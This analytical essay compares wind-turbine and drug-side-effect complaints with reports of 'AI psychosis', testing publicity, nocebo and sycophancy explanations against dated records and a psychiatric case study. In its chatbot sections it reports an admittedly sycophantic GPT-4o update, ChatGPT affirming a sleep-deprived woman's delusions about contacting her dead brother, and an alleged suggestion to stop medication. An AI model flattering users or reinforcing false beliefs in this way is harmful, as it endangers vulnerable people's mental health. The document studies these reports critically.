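Wind-farm neighbours have lived beside turbines for far longer than any blinded trial lasted, and investigators can use the dates and places of their complaints to test rival explanations. If turbines make people ill directly, complaints should begin after the turbines start, similar farms should produce similar numbers of complaints, and people exposed to more noise should be worse affected. If fear makes people ill, their symptoms should begin after an alarming story or a local campaign reaches them.

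Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity, not by a rise in harm. It changes when people report an illness but not when they fell ill. An investigator therefore needs both dates, but many collections of complaints record only one.

### Australian wind farms

Chapman, St. George and colleagues (2013), in *The Pattern of Complaints about Australian Wind Farms*, applied this test to all 51 wind farms that operated in Australia between 1993 and 2012. They asked the companies about complaints of noise or ill health, then looked for more in media records and submissions to three government inquiries. They found 129 complainants, or about one in 254 people living within five kilometres of a wind farm.

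Six wind farms accounted for 94 of the 129 complainants, and 33 farms had none, including every farm in Western Australia and Tasmania. Of the complainants, 116 first complained after March 2009, around the time campaigners began to focus on health. Chapman and colleagues conclude that the complaints resemble a "communicated disease", in which a nocebo effect probably plays an important part.

The date is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's list of farms, 104 of those 116 people lived near farms that opened in March 2009 or later, so they could not have complained about working turbines any earlier. At the 35 farms already running, 13 people complained before March 2009 and 12 in the nearly four years afterwards. The second period was shorter, so the rate probably rose, but by much less than the ninefold increase in the national totals.

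Two of the older wind farms fit the publicity explanation better. Eight turbines at Crookwell in New South Wales ran for 13 and a half years before anyone complained, and the first complaint at Lake Bonney in South Australia came after more than seven years. Some neighbours of wind farms say turbines make them ill within minutes, which is hard to reconcile with such long delays. But the two farms had only six complainants between them.

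The 33 farms without complaints had about 21,600 people living nearby, but this is weaker evidence against a direct effect than it sounds, because about 17,000 of them lived near four small sites with seven turbines in total. One of these sites was a single turbine three or four kilometres from a suburb of Newcastle, where hardly anyone would expect complaints under either theory.

Only about 1,600 people lived near the larger wind farms (at least 10 megawatts) that drew no complaints. The average rate for larger farms was one complainant per 104 residents, which would predict about 15 complainants among them. The absence of any still needs explaining, although complaints cluster in households and neighbourhoods, so chance could play a bigger part than that figure suggests. Chapman and colleagues think it implausible that nobody near a Western Australian wind farm was susceptible, but fewer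 than 300 people lived near that state's larger farms, where the average rate would predict only two or three complainants.

Larger farms were also more likely to have complaints (16 of 34, compared with two of the 17 smaller ones; p = 0.013), as we would expect if noise had a direct effect. Among the larger farms, turbines at those that opened from March 2009 averaged about 2.1 megawatts, compared with 1.8 at the older ones. That difference is small compared with the large change in complaints. This weakens the argument that opponents of wind farms sometimes make, that turbines became more harmful as they grew.

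In the study, complaints were most strongly associated with local opposition. Fifteen of the 16 farms with an active opposition group had complaints, compared with three of the 35 without one. (The paper's text says every farm with opposition had complaints, but its list includes an exception, Hallett 1.) Campaigners may have caused the complaints, or they may have gone where people were already unhappy, as the wind developer told Joshi. The list doesn't give the date each group became active, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

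At the Waubra wind farm in Victoria, the first complaint came as soon as the turbines started in March 2009. A campaign group's full-page newspaper advertisement about "Waubra Disease" appeared eight months later, so it cannot have caused that complaint. But the company said that even before the farm opened, people had complained that they expected health problems. At Macarthur, also in Victoria, the first complaint came two days after two of the 140 turbines began operating. This fits a nocebo effect better than a direct effect of the turbines, unless the complainant lived very close to those two.

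Early complaints may also be missing. The inquiries took place in 2011 and 2012, and the media records began in August 2011, so someone who complained in 2004 and then gave up might appear only in a company's files. Chapman and colleagues reply that campaigners would have publicised any earlier cases they could find. That is a fair answer for dramatic illnesses, but a weaker one for lost sleep.

A more serious problem is that the study counts noise complaints together with health complaints. A resident who hears turbines at night and complains after a public meeting may have been sleeping badly for months, in which case the meeting prompted the complaint but did not cause the poor sleep. Some of the complaints stopped after the companies took measures such as double glazing, which suggests that audible noise was at least part of the cause.

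### Surveys that begin with the noise

Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by choosing homes near turbines, estimating the noise at each one, and asking everyone the same questions. This finds many more unhappy people than counting complaints does. *Response to Noise Emitted by Wind Farms* reports that 46 per cent of survey respondents said turbine noise annoyed them outdoors, while fewer than 0.5 per cent of the Australian neighbours had complained. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Australian one covers people up to five kilometres away, but a lack of complaints does not mean that nobody is disturbed.

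Health Canada, the national health ministry, surveyed 1,238 households at various distances from wind turbines. It found more annoyance where the calculated noise was louder, but not more illness or worse sleep. Michaud, Marro and McNamee (2018), in *The association between self-reported and objective measures of health*, used the same survey to examine how health was related to annoyance with several turbine features, including noise. Annoyance may harm health, but people in poor health may also be more easily annoyed.

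A Danish study used addresses and prescription records, so its data didn't depend on anyone complaining or answering a questionnaire. It covered 583,968 addresses, according to the review *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Sound*. The researchers calculated turbine noise at each address and compared it with the use of prescribed sleep medication, adjusting for age, income, education and other confounders. The odds ratio was 1.14 (1 would mean no link), with a margin of error from 0.98 to 1.33. Chance could explain this result, but it is also compatible with a modest harm. The link was strongest among older people, who would be a sensible group to study next.

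Audible noise has a clearer link with self-reported sleep problems. *Health Effects Related to Wind Turbine Noise Exposure*, a systematic review, found that sleep disturbance rose with A-weighted noise in three of four larger studies. In one of these, a survey of 725 people in the Netherlands, the odds of disturbed sleep were about three times as high above 45 dBA as below 30 dBA, with a wide confidence interval of 1.35 to 6.60, according to *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*. In the same survey, psychological distress was linked to how annoyed people were, not to the sound level.

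Qu and Tsuchiya (2021), in *Perceptions of Wind Turbine Noise and Self-Reported Health in Suburban Residential Areas*, also found that annoyance rose with calculated turbine noise among 359 people in the UK. The survey with the 46 per cent figure is a partial exception, because annoyance hardly differed between homes with calculated noise below 40 decibels (47 per cent) and above 45 (51 per cent). It did vary with distance: 53 per cent of people within 400 metres of a turbine were annoyed outdoors, compared with 33 per cent of those more than 800 metres away. Perhaps the noise calculations were inaccurate for individual homes, or people who could see the turbines better disliked them more.

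So annoyance usually rises with audible noise, and a campaign cannot fully explain it. The evidence that illness rises with noise is much weaker. None of these surveys isolates the effect of infrasound, because homes with more of it also tend to have more audible noise and a closer view of the turbines.

Researchers could do the same around a data centre such as xAI's in Southaven. They would need to measure noise at a sample of homes, including the homes of people who have never complained, and record what residents have heard about infrasound.

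### How publicity affects reports about drugs

Drug regulators have long had to interpret waves of reports from doctors and patients about suspected side effects. They look for patterns that the original trials were too small to detect, but they usually don't know how many people took the drug without any trouble.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to these databases, calls the effect of publicity on reporting "notoriety bias". For example, reports of heart failure in people taking a group of diabetes drugs rose after warnings and prominent publications, before anyone had established that the drugs were responsible. Publicity about one drug can also affect reports about similar ones. After manufacturers withdrew the statin cerivastatin, which could destroy muscle tissue, reports of the same problem with other statins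 increased.

Those reports were not necessarily mistaken, since other statins can also cause this injury, though rarely. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* estimates that only about 6 per cent of side effects reach the American database. Suppose a drug injures 1,000 people and 6 per cent of them report it. There will be 60 reports. If a news story raises the share to 18 per cent, there will be 180, even though the number of injuries hasn't changed, and the extra 120 reports will all come from people the drug injured.

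The regulator would also see 180 reports if the drug had started injuring three times as many people, or if 120 people with unrelated illnesses had blamed it after seeing the news. The regulator can't tell from the total which explanation is right. Publicity can also distort which harms people report. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants, notes that people may readily report striking events such as suicidal behaviour, while less obvious harms go unreported.

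Publicity could cause symptoms as well as reports. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* cites van Hunsel and colleagues' finding that media coverage of statin side effects significantly increased reports from patients. Given the SAMSON results, a nocebo effect may well have caused some of the symptoms in those reports.

Investigators shouldn't assume that publicity explains every surge in complaints. The guide to drug databases says that recent studies have played down publicity's importance for detecting new side effects, and it recommends comparing reports from before and after the publicity. Investigators can also check whether people already linked the exposure to the illness. The hydroxychloroquine study examined reports of pemphigus, a blistering skin disease, in people taking the drug, which had been constantly in the news during the COVID-19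 pandemic. Almost nobody had connected the two, so news coverage was unlikely to have made people think of that illness.

### The timing of chatbot complaints

For chatbots, product changes, press coverage and growth in use all came close together. The table sets them beside the dated complaints and records.

| Period | Products and users | Publicity | Complaints and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March 2025 | | Little coverage | Two of the eight federal complaints that Gizmodo published |
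| April 2025 | ChatGPT gains memory across conversations; a flattering GPT-4o update on 25 April | Little coverage | Three more of the eight, and probably a fourth |
| May to June 2025 | | First prominent stories, including one in The New York Times on 13 June | One of the eight; a search of Danish psychiatric notes ends on 12 June |
| July to August 2025 | About 700 million weekly ChatGPT users; OpenAI replaces GPT-4o | "AI psychosis" spreads as a label | The last one or two of the eight; the Human Line Project begins its survey on 7 August |
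| September 2025 to February 2026 | Over 900 million weekly users by the end of February | A federal inquiry and many stories about lawsuits | The survey continues until 2 February |

Gizmodo received only 93 complaints about ChatGPT that people had sent to the Federal Trade Commission over about a year, including some about subscription problems and one about a sick puppy. It printed the eight that stood out to its journalists, so their dates can't show whether complaints about mental health were increasing.

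Some people complained before most of the publicity. The Utah mother wrote in March 2025. A user in Pennsylvania described being misled by ChatGPT between 3 and 5 April, and one in Washington State described a distressing conversation on 11 April. A complaint from North Carolina is dated July, but it describes about two and a half weeks of use beginning on 9 April, so it was probably written at the end of April.

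The Utah, Pennsylvania and Washington complaints also describe events before the GPT-4o update. The Decoder dates that update to 25 April and quotes OpenAI's admission that it made the model "noticeably more sycophantic", meaning more inclined to flatter users and agree with them. Neither the update nor the later news stories can have caused the harm these complaints describe. Earlier versions of ChatGPT might have caused it, or something else might have.

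Later complaints are harder to interpret. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against several AI companies. One person was horrified by a remark that ChatGPT made after a son's funeral, and added that they could understand "why people are going mad with AI". This person had evidently heard the stories, which may have prompted the complaint without contributing to the distress. In September 2025 the FTC itself drew attention by asking six companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, about the safety of their chatbots as companions (Fortune, 2025). Any increase in complaints after that could be a response to the inquiry.

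The largest set of dates when harm began comes from the Human Line Project's survey. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of its reports. Only 86 gave the month and year the harm began, mostly between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that growing use might explain this, but also point to the April update and the new memory feature.

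The survey could have produced some of the pattern. It opened in August 2025, after months of publicity, and people whose trouble was recent were probably more likely to find it than people who had recovered in 2023. Recent cases would then dominate even if the rate of harm had never changed. This bias would not easily explain why fewer reports gave dates after September, because the survey stayed open until February. Perhaps most people responded in the first few weeks, or perhaps harm did peak in mid-2025. Knowing when each person filled in the form would help to decide between these explanations.

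The GPT-4o update is also an incomplete explanation. OpenAI withdrew it within days, so it might have started delusions that lasted for months, but it is unlikely to have started new ones in August. User growth doesn't explain the pattern well either. ChatGPT gained roughly 200 million weekly users between August 2025 and February 2026, so if harm followed the number of users, it should have kept rising after September. However, the number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because a few people who talk to a chatbot all night may account for more of the harm than millions who ask it for recipes.

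Search interest does little to show whether complaints follow the exposure or the publicity. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in 2023 that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. PsyPost reports that monthly views of his article rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025, shortly after the update and during a surge in news coverage. Worried relatives, journalists and curious readers would all have contributed to those views.

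A further problem with searches for "AI psychosis" is that someone who searches for the phrase may not know anybody who is ill. In August, The Washington Post's *What is ‘AI psychosis’ and how can ChatGPT affect your mental health?* (2025) reported that posts using the phrase had gone viral in the preceding weeks. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) warns that people now risk using the phrase as slang for ordinary heavy use or a chatbot's mistakes.

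Even the press coverage is difficult to date. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, analysed 71 news articles published between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, covering 36 cases. The search allowed articles from November 2022 onwards but missed the New York Times story of June 2025. It took only the first 100 Google News results for each query, which probably favoured recent articles.

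Their review is more useful as a record of what readers were told. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, while only four of all 71 articles mentioned another possible explanation for the harm. A family that reads such coverage could easily become more confident that a chatbot was to blame. Lawsuits also come months after the events they describe, so a burst of news about them does not reliably show when people became ill.

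### Records made before the story broke

The best evidence against stimulated reporting is a record made before the publicity. Researchers in Østergaard's group searched the psychiatric notes of nearly 54,000 Danish patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The notes end on 12 June 2025, the day before the New York Times story, so that story cannot have influenced them.

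Publicity could still have had some earlier influence, since a few stories had appeared in May and Østergaard's 2023 warning may have made psychiatrists in his own region more alert. He thinks part of the rise in such notes over time reflects greater awareness among staff. It's also impossible to tell from the notes what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. But the notes make it hard to argue that the whole problem began with the press coverage of summer 2025.

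Medical records can also count against a complaint. Chapman and colleagues describe a case in Ontario in which residents said a wind farm had made them ill. The case collapsed after the tribunal asked for their medical records to see whether the problems had begun before the turbines started running. The residents' unwillingness to hand over private records doesn't prove that they were wrong, but without the records the tribunal could not check when the problems began.

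Chat logs could be better still, because they timestamp both the exposure and some of the symptoms. If a man's log shows him telling ChatGPT in March 2025 that he has been chosen to save the world, he did not get that idea from a news story published that June. If he had already written the same thing to his sister in January, before he started using the chatbot, the chatbot did not start the delusion, though it may have made it worse.

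Comparing chatbots would help separate the effects of the April update from those of the publicity. The update changed ChatGPT but not Claude or Gemini, whereas users of all three could read the news. If new delusions increased in late April only among ChatGPT users, the update would be the likelier cause. If reports about every chatbot increased after 13 June, including reports of delusions that had begun long before, stimulated reporting would explain them better. Researchers would need to count cases by week, because the update and the New York Times story fall in the same quarter.

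## Does the nocebo explanation carry over to chatbots?

The nocebo explanation carries over only partly. Someone who has read that chatbots damage the mind could well become anxious while using one, or start to notice every name they forget. Delusions are harder to explain this way, because a person who develops them during long conversations with a chatbot usually seems to trust it.

### How a chatbot differs from a hum

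People can't perceive the infrasound they blame, whereas a chatbot acts through words they read. This makes a sham exposure harder to build for chatbots. A silent loudspeaker works as a sham for infrasound because nobody in the room can tell that it is silent, but people would notice if a blank screen replaced a conversation.

Researchers can still hide which chatbot a person is using. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six GPT and Claude models. Two-thirds of them had first read a page introducing a different model. The same method could test a suspect feature such as flattery. Half the volunteers would get a version that flatters them and half a version that disagrees when it should, without being told which. Some would guess from the replies, so the researchers should ask volunteers which version they think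 they had. The experiment would compare only two chatbots, so it couldn't show whether using either is worse than using no chatbot.

In another respect chatbots are easier to investigate, because logs preserve what was said. A recording of infrasound shows how strong it was but not how it could have caused a headache. Suppose a log shows that a chatbot told a man at 2 a.m. that his equation could break all encryption, and that he emailed a government agency about it the next morning. If he had never made the claim before, the investigator can trace it to a particular message. This doesn't show that he would have stayed well without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic might find the same significance in a newspaper, or keep pressing the chatbot until it agrees, so the investigator has to read the man's messages as well as the replies.

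Another reason to read both sides of the conversation is that expectation can alter the exposure itself. Fear of infrasound doesn't change the sound level in a bedroom, but fear of a chatbot may change what a person types, and therefore what the chatbot replies. As a result, two people who use the same model on the same night may not have the same exposure.

### Changing the description but not the chatbot

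Expectation could affect complaints about chatbots by changing what people feel while they use one, how they or their families later explain an illness, or what they tell a doctor or regulator. Only the first is a nocebo effect. The second is misattribution, and the third is stimulated reporting. Showing that a news story influenced a complaint therefore doesn't establish which of these happened.

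Several experiments have changed what people believe about an AI system without changing the system. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to talk to a mental-health support chatbot for about half an hour. They told a third of the participants that the chatbot had no motives, a third that it cared about them, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. About half the participants used GPT-3, an early language model, and the others used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

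The table gives the average ratings. Trust runs from 1 to 7 and frustration from 1 to 20.

| | Told it was manipulative | Told it had no motives | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3: frustration | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| ELIZA: frustration | 11.4 | 13.5 | 14.4 |

The description clearly changed how much people trusted GPT-3. The gap between "manipulative" and "caring" is about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is large for a single statement. But the frustration score, which also covered feeling insecure, discouraged, stressed and annoyed, gives no sign of a nocebo effect. With GPT-3 the three groups' scores differed by no more than chance would explain. With ELIZA the people who had heard the warning were the least frustrated, perhaps because they had expected less. (That could be luck too, since the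 researchers compared 22 measures for each chatbot.)

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that fewer than half of the people told that the chatbot was manipulative believed this, compared with 88 per cent of those told that it was caring.

MIT News also describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the chatbot was caring wrote to it more warmly and got warmer replies, while conversations became more negative among people who thought it was manipulative. This is the best available evidence that expectation changes what users are exposed to, but it is weak. The researchers grouped people by what they concluded about the chatbot, not by what they had been assigned to hear about it, so an unpleasant conversation could have caused the suspicion. The averages in the supplementary tables imply that only about 16 GPT-3 users thought it was manipulative, and the trend explains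 at most about 3 per cent of the variation in tone.

Morabito and colleagues found that expectations can persist after people have some experience with a model. Before using their model, people who had read an inflated description rated it 0.43 standard deviations higher for usefulness and ease of use, and 0.66 higher for intelligence, than people who had read a deflated one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the first group was using weaker models on average. The quality of participants' work depended on the real model, and the description had no detectable effect on it.

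Other experiments also found larger effects on opinions than on performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) analysed 255 people who unscrambled words, some of whom wrongly believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to suit them. People who thought it was responding to their mistakes expected to do better and afterwards thought they had, but both effects were small (correlations of 0.24 and 0.17) and they made about as many errors as everyone else. People who thought it was reading their faces through a webcam showed no clear effect. In a second experiment, 100 people each worked both with and without the imaginary webcam system, and they had a higher opinion of their own performance with it.

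In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and sometimes told them that AI was assisting it. The students' expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 out of 7, but their speed, accuracy, perceived effort and ratings of the mouse did not detectably improve. A study this small could miss a modest effect.

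In interviews, however, many of the same students described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster, and one said that it had spared them large hand movements. Investigators collecting complaints about chatbots may likewise get different answers from the same person on the same day, depending on whether they ask "What did the chatbot do to you?" or use a standard anxiety questionnaire.

All these experiments were short, and most raised hopes instead of fears. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried to produce a nocebo effect. They told 33 people that an AI system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and told 31 others that it had helped. Everyone identified letters that flashed on a screen, with the system supposedly on for half the time, but again there was no AI.

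The negative description had no detectable effect on perceived workload or on skin conductance, a measure of physical arousal. Participants still expected, on average, to do better with the AI. In an online repeat with 90 people, those who had to prove they understood the warning were less optimistic, but still averaged 4.6 out of 7, where 4 was neutral.

The researchers created little fear, so their experiment is not good evidence that fear of AI is harmless. Fewer than half the participants in the laboratory fully believed that the system existed, and a dry description of a letter-recognition aid is much less frightening than a news story about a teenager's suicide. The experiment is worth repeating with a chatbot and a real news report.

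Beliefs can also make a conversation less comforting. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin, Perry and colleagues showed people sympathetic AI-written messages. Hebrew University reports that people in nine studies, with over 6,000 participants in total, found the same messages more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. Someone who says talking to a chatbot left them feeling empty may be reacting partly to knowing it was a machine. That reaction is real, and rewriting the replies might not remove it.

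### How labels spread

Complaints about chatbots mostly concern psychological effects, so research on mental-health campaigns may be a closer guide than research on turbines. *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* (Sandra and Inzlicht, 2026) describes the prevalence inflation hypothesis, which Foulkes and Andrews proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, campaigns help some people recognise real distress but lead others to interpret ordinary worry or sadness as a disorder. Some of those people then develop new symptoms because they expect them, or because they start avoiding things that make them anxious.

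Sandra's team tested part of this idea on 215 young adults who did not have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each attended a workshop on ADHD, the same workshop with a ten-minute lesson on the nocebo effect, or a workshop on sleep. After the ADHD workshop, the share who strongly suspected they had ADHD rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and was still 50 per cent a week later, according to University of Toronto's *ADHD awareness may increase false self-diagnosis among young adults*. Their symptoms did not change. A week after the workshop with the nocebo lesson, the share was about 35 per cent, compared with 30 per cent in the sleep group, according to PsyPost's *Learning about the nocebo effect prevents false ADHD self-diagnosis, study shows*.

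So the workshop changed how people explained their experiences, but didn't make the experiences worse, at least within a week. A widely shared list of signs of "AI psychosis" could have a similar effect on heavy chatbot users. A regulator would then receive more complaints even though nobody had become more ill. This is less plausible for severe cases, because few people spend weeks believing that a chatbot has chosen them to save the world, whereas everyone is distracted sometimes and can easily think they have ADHD.

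Warnings can also affect mood. Sandra and Inzlicht cite an experiment in which people who had learned about the harms of loneliness felt lonelier and sadder after spending time alone. They also cite a review of 12 studies of trigger warnings, which alert people to distressing material ahead. The warnings made people more anxious beforehand and often did not reduce their distress afterwards. Being alone or watching a disturbing film is more like using a chatbot than sitting near a silent loudspeaker is, because people know what they are experiencing and the warning changes what it means to them.

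The name of an illness can matter too. Crichton and colleagues argue that "wind turbine syndrome" made a collection of common complaints sound like a recognised disease. They cite evidence that people who adopt such a label for their symptoms worry more and are harder to reassure if an investigation finds no link. "AI psychosis" has the same drawback, and it also implies that AI caused the illness.

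### Is "AI psychosis" a moral panic?

A moral panic is public alarm out of proportion to the danger. People who call "AI psychosis" a moral panic usually mean both that the alarm is exaggerated and that there is little or no real harm.

The first claim has some support. The phrase spread much faster than the research, and hardly any of the articles that Chung and colleagues examined mentioned another possible explanation for the harm. New technologies have also caused false alarms before. Crichton and colleagues describe an experiment in which a television report about the dangers of Wi-Fi made people more worried and more likely to have symptoms when researchers pretended to switch on a Wi-Fi signal.

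But people can panic about a real danger, so exaggerated coverage doesn't show that the harm is imaginary. An important difference from Wi-Fi is that a chatbot can advise someone to stop taking their medication, as the mother in Utah alleged ChatGPT had done. Both her complaint and the Danish psychiatric notes predate most of the publicity.

"Moral panic" is therefore at best half right. Whether the alarm is out of proportion depends on how often chatbots cause or worsen psychosis, and the volume of news coverage doesn't measure that.

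### Delusions and vaguer complaints

A nocebo effect requires someone to expect harm, but people who are losing the ability to recognise that their beliefs may be symptoms of an illness seldom expect harm from the chatbot. Jim, the sign-maker, thought that Grok was alive and kept going back to it. If expectations contribute to delusions, favourable ones seem more dangerous. In Pataranutaporn and colleagues' experiment, people told that GPT-3 cared about them rated the effectiveness of its mental-health advice 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.7 among those told that it had no motives. Someone who thinks a chatbot is wise and devoted to them has more reason to believe it when it calls them a genius.

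This argument is not an established finding, and it probably has exceptions. For example, a person who is already becoming paranoid might read that chatbots drive people mad and conclude that ChatGPT is attacking them. The story would then have shaped the delusion, though not necessarily caused the illness.

Researchers could test the argument using chat logs and messages to friends. It would be wrong if most people whose delusions involved a chatbot had said beforehand that they feared what it might do to their minds. Researchers could also study milder false beliefs in healthy volunteers by varying whether a chatbot flatters them about a mediocre business idea and, separately, whether the introduction describes the chatbot as brilliant or as prone to flattery. This would show whether high expectations make flattery more persuasive, although such beliefs are far less serious than psychosis.

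The nocebo explanation is more plausible for complaints such as anxiety, poor concentration or a feeling of mental dullness, which are common anyway and vary from day to day. Someone who reads that chatbots weaken memory may blame ChatGPT the next time she forgets a name. But she could be right, because if she has stopped writing or calculating for herself, she may be getting worse at those skills through lack of practice, whatever she has read.

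To separate these possibilities, researchers could give everyone the same chatbot for a few weeks and tell half of them that users of this version had complained of mental dullness. If those people felt duller than the others but did equally well on tests of memory and reasoning, expectation would explain the feeling. A third group with no chatbot would show whether using one lowered test scores. If the warning raised complaints of dullness from 10 to 20 per cent, the researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which is more than took part in most of the experiments on beliefs about AI.

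## What can individual cases and collected reports about chatbots show?

Expectation rarely explains a chatbot user's delusions, but a single case can seldom show which other explanation is right. One woman's doctors read her chat logs and followed her through two episodes of psychosis, but could not say whether she would have become ill without ChatGPT.

### A woman looking for her brother

In *You're Not Crazy*, Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms A. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, and took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. She had worked with language models and understood the technology, but had never used a chatbot.

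She started using GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after losing 36 hours of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years before. In between mundane questions, she asked ChatGPT if he had left an AI copy of himself for her to discover. During another sleepless night, she gave ChatGPT more details about him, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

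ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. But it listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

Several hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors withheld the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions disappeared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

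Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. (The abstract says she stopped the antipsychotic, but the fuller account says the psychiatrist did.) She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and long conversations about a relationship. By then it was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, air travel left her short of sleep and the delusions about her brother returned. She also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back into hospital, took cariprazine again and left after three days without persistent delusions.

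One woman's psychosis went away during a break from ChatGPT and came back after she resumed using it. This looks like dechallenge and rechallenge, but several other things stopped and restarted at about the same time.

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 36 hours lost, then another sleepless night | Sedative at bedtime when needed | Short of sleep after air travel |
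| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Withheld | Taking it again |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it again |
| Antipsychotic | None | Yes | Stopped |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o, which encouraged her | Apparently not using it | GPT-5, with little encouragement |

Any of the first four rows could explain the pattern, alone or in combination. Stimulants and lost sleep carry risks, and antidepressants can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder, a diagnosis her doctors had not ruled out. Isolating the chatbot's effect would have meant restarting only the conversations while keeping her sleep and drugs the same, which no responsible doctor would try on a patient who had just left hospital.

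Pierre and colleagues say that the second episode arose "largely without encouragement from ChatGPT", which is some evidence that the chatbot's role was more coincidental than causal. But she had already held the belief once, and a delusion that first took hold during a night of encouragement might need much less encouragement to return.

After reading the logs from before her first admission, Pierre and colleagues also concluded that the chatbot had helped form her delusions. The two conclusions are compatible, because lost sleep and a stimulant could have made her psychotic while ChatGPT shaped what she believed and made her surer of it.

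### Grading a single case

Drug-safety specialists often have to judge whether a drug caused one patient's illness, and they have standard ways of grading the answer. Manjhi, Singh and Kumar (2024), in *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions*, set out the system of the World Health Organization and its partner, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre. The system has four grades, which are certain, probable, possible and unlikely. It also has two labels for reports that need more data or that nobody can assess. Treating ChatGPT as the suspected drug, Ms A's first episode meets the criteria as follows:

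- Timing. The top three grades all require a believable interval between the exposure and the illness. She became delusional during a period of heavy use, so the case passes.
- Other explanations. "Probable" requires that disease or other drugs are unlikely to be responsible. The case fails here, because of the stimulant and a possible bipolar disorder.
- Response to withdrawal. "Probable" also requires a reasonable response when the exposure stops. She recovered, but on an antipsychotic, so the response is unclear. "Possible" allows for that.
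- Rechallenge. Only "certain" can require this, and her relapse is too confounded to count.
- A specific illness. "Certain" requires a distinctive medical event, and delusions have many causes.

The grade is therefore "possible".

The other common method is the Naranjo scale, which gives points for the answers to ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on drug-induced liver injury, prints the questions with instructions for answering them. A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 means it probably did, 1 to 4 means it possibly did, and 0 or less means the link is doubtful. The table scores Ms A's case twice. The strict column follows the instructions closely, and the generous column gives ChatGPT's accusers the benefit of the doubt.

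| Question | Ms A and ChatGPT | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conclusive earlier reports? | None in 2025, some case reports since | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Did it begin after the exposure? | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 3. Did it improve on stopping? | Yes, but with antipsychotics | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Did it return on restarting? | Yes, but much else had changed | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Could other causes explain it? | Yes | −1 | −1 |
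| 6. Did it return on a placebo? | Nobody tested this | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Toxic level in the blood? | Does not apply | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Worse at a higher dose? | Unclear | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Similar reaction in the past? | No earlier chatbot use | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence of the illness? | Hospital staff observed it | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 (possible) | 6 (probable) |

The strict score is fairer because three of the four extra points in the generous column come from her recovery and relapse, and her drugs and sleep confound that evidence. LiverTox's instructions give no credit for improvement that follows treatment of an underlying disease, and they require an "unequivocal" return of the illness at a similar dose.

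On the same scale, methylphenidate gets 3 points on the strict reading and 6 on the generous one. Its one-point lead on the strict reading comes from the first question, because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. LiverTox says that when several drugs are suspected, investigators should blame the one with the highest score. They would then blame methylphenidate, by a single point, because its risk was already known. Any new kind of exposure would miss that point, so a slightly lower Naranjo score is a poor reason to clear a chatbot.

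A case with fewer rival causes would score higher. If Ms A had slept normally and taken no drugs, and a thorough examination had found no other explanation, her case would have gained 2 points on the fifth question instead of losing 1. Her strict score would have risen to 5, which is "probable".

These grades also depend on the choice of scale. In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven assessors graded 40 suspected drug reactions with the Naranjo scale and a newer one. Of the 280 assessments made with each scale, 8 were "definite" on the Naranjo scale and 125 on the newer one. The assessors agreed with one another only moderately on either scale.

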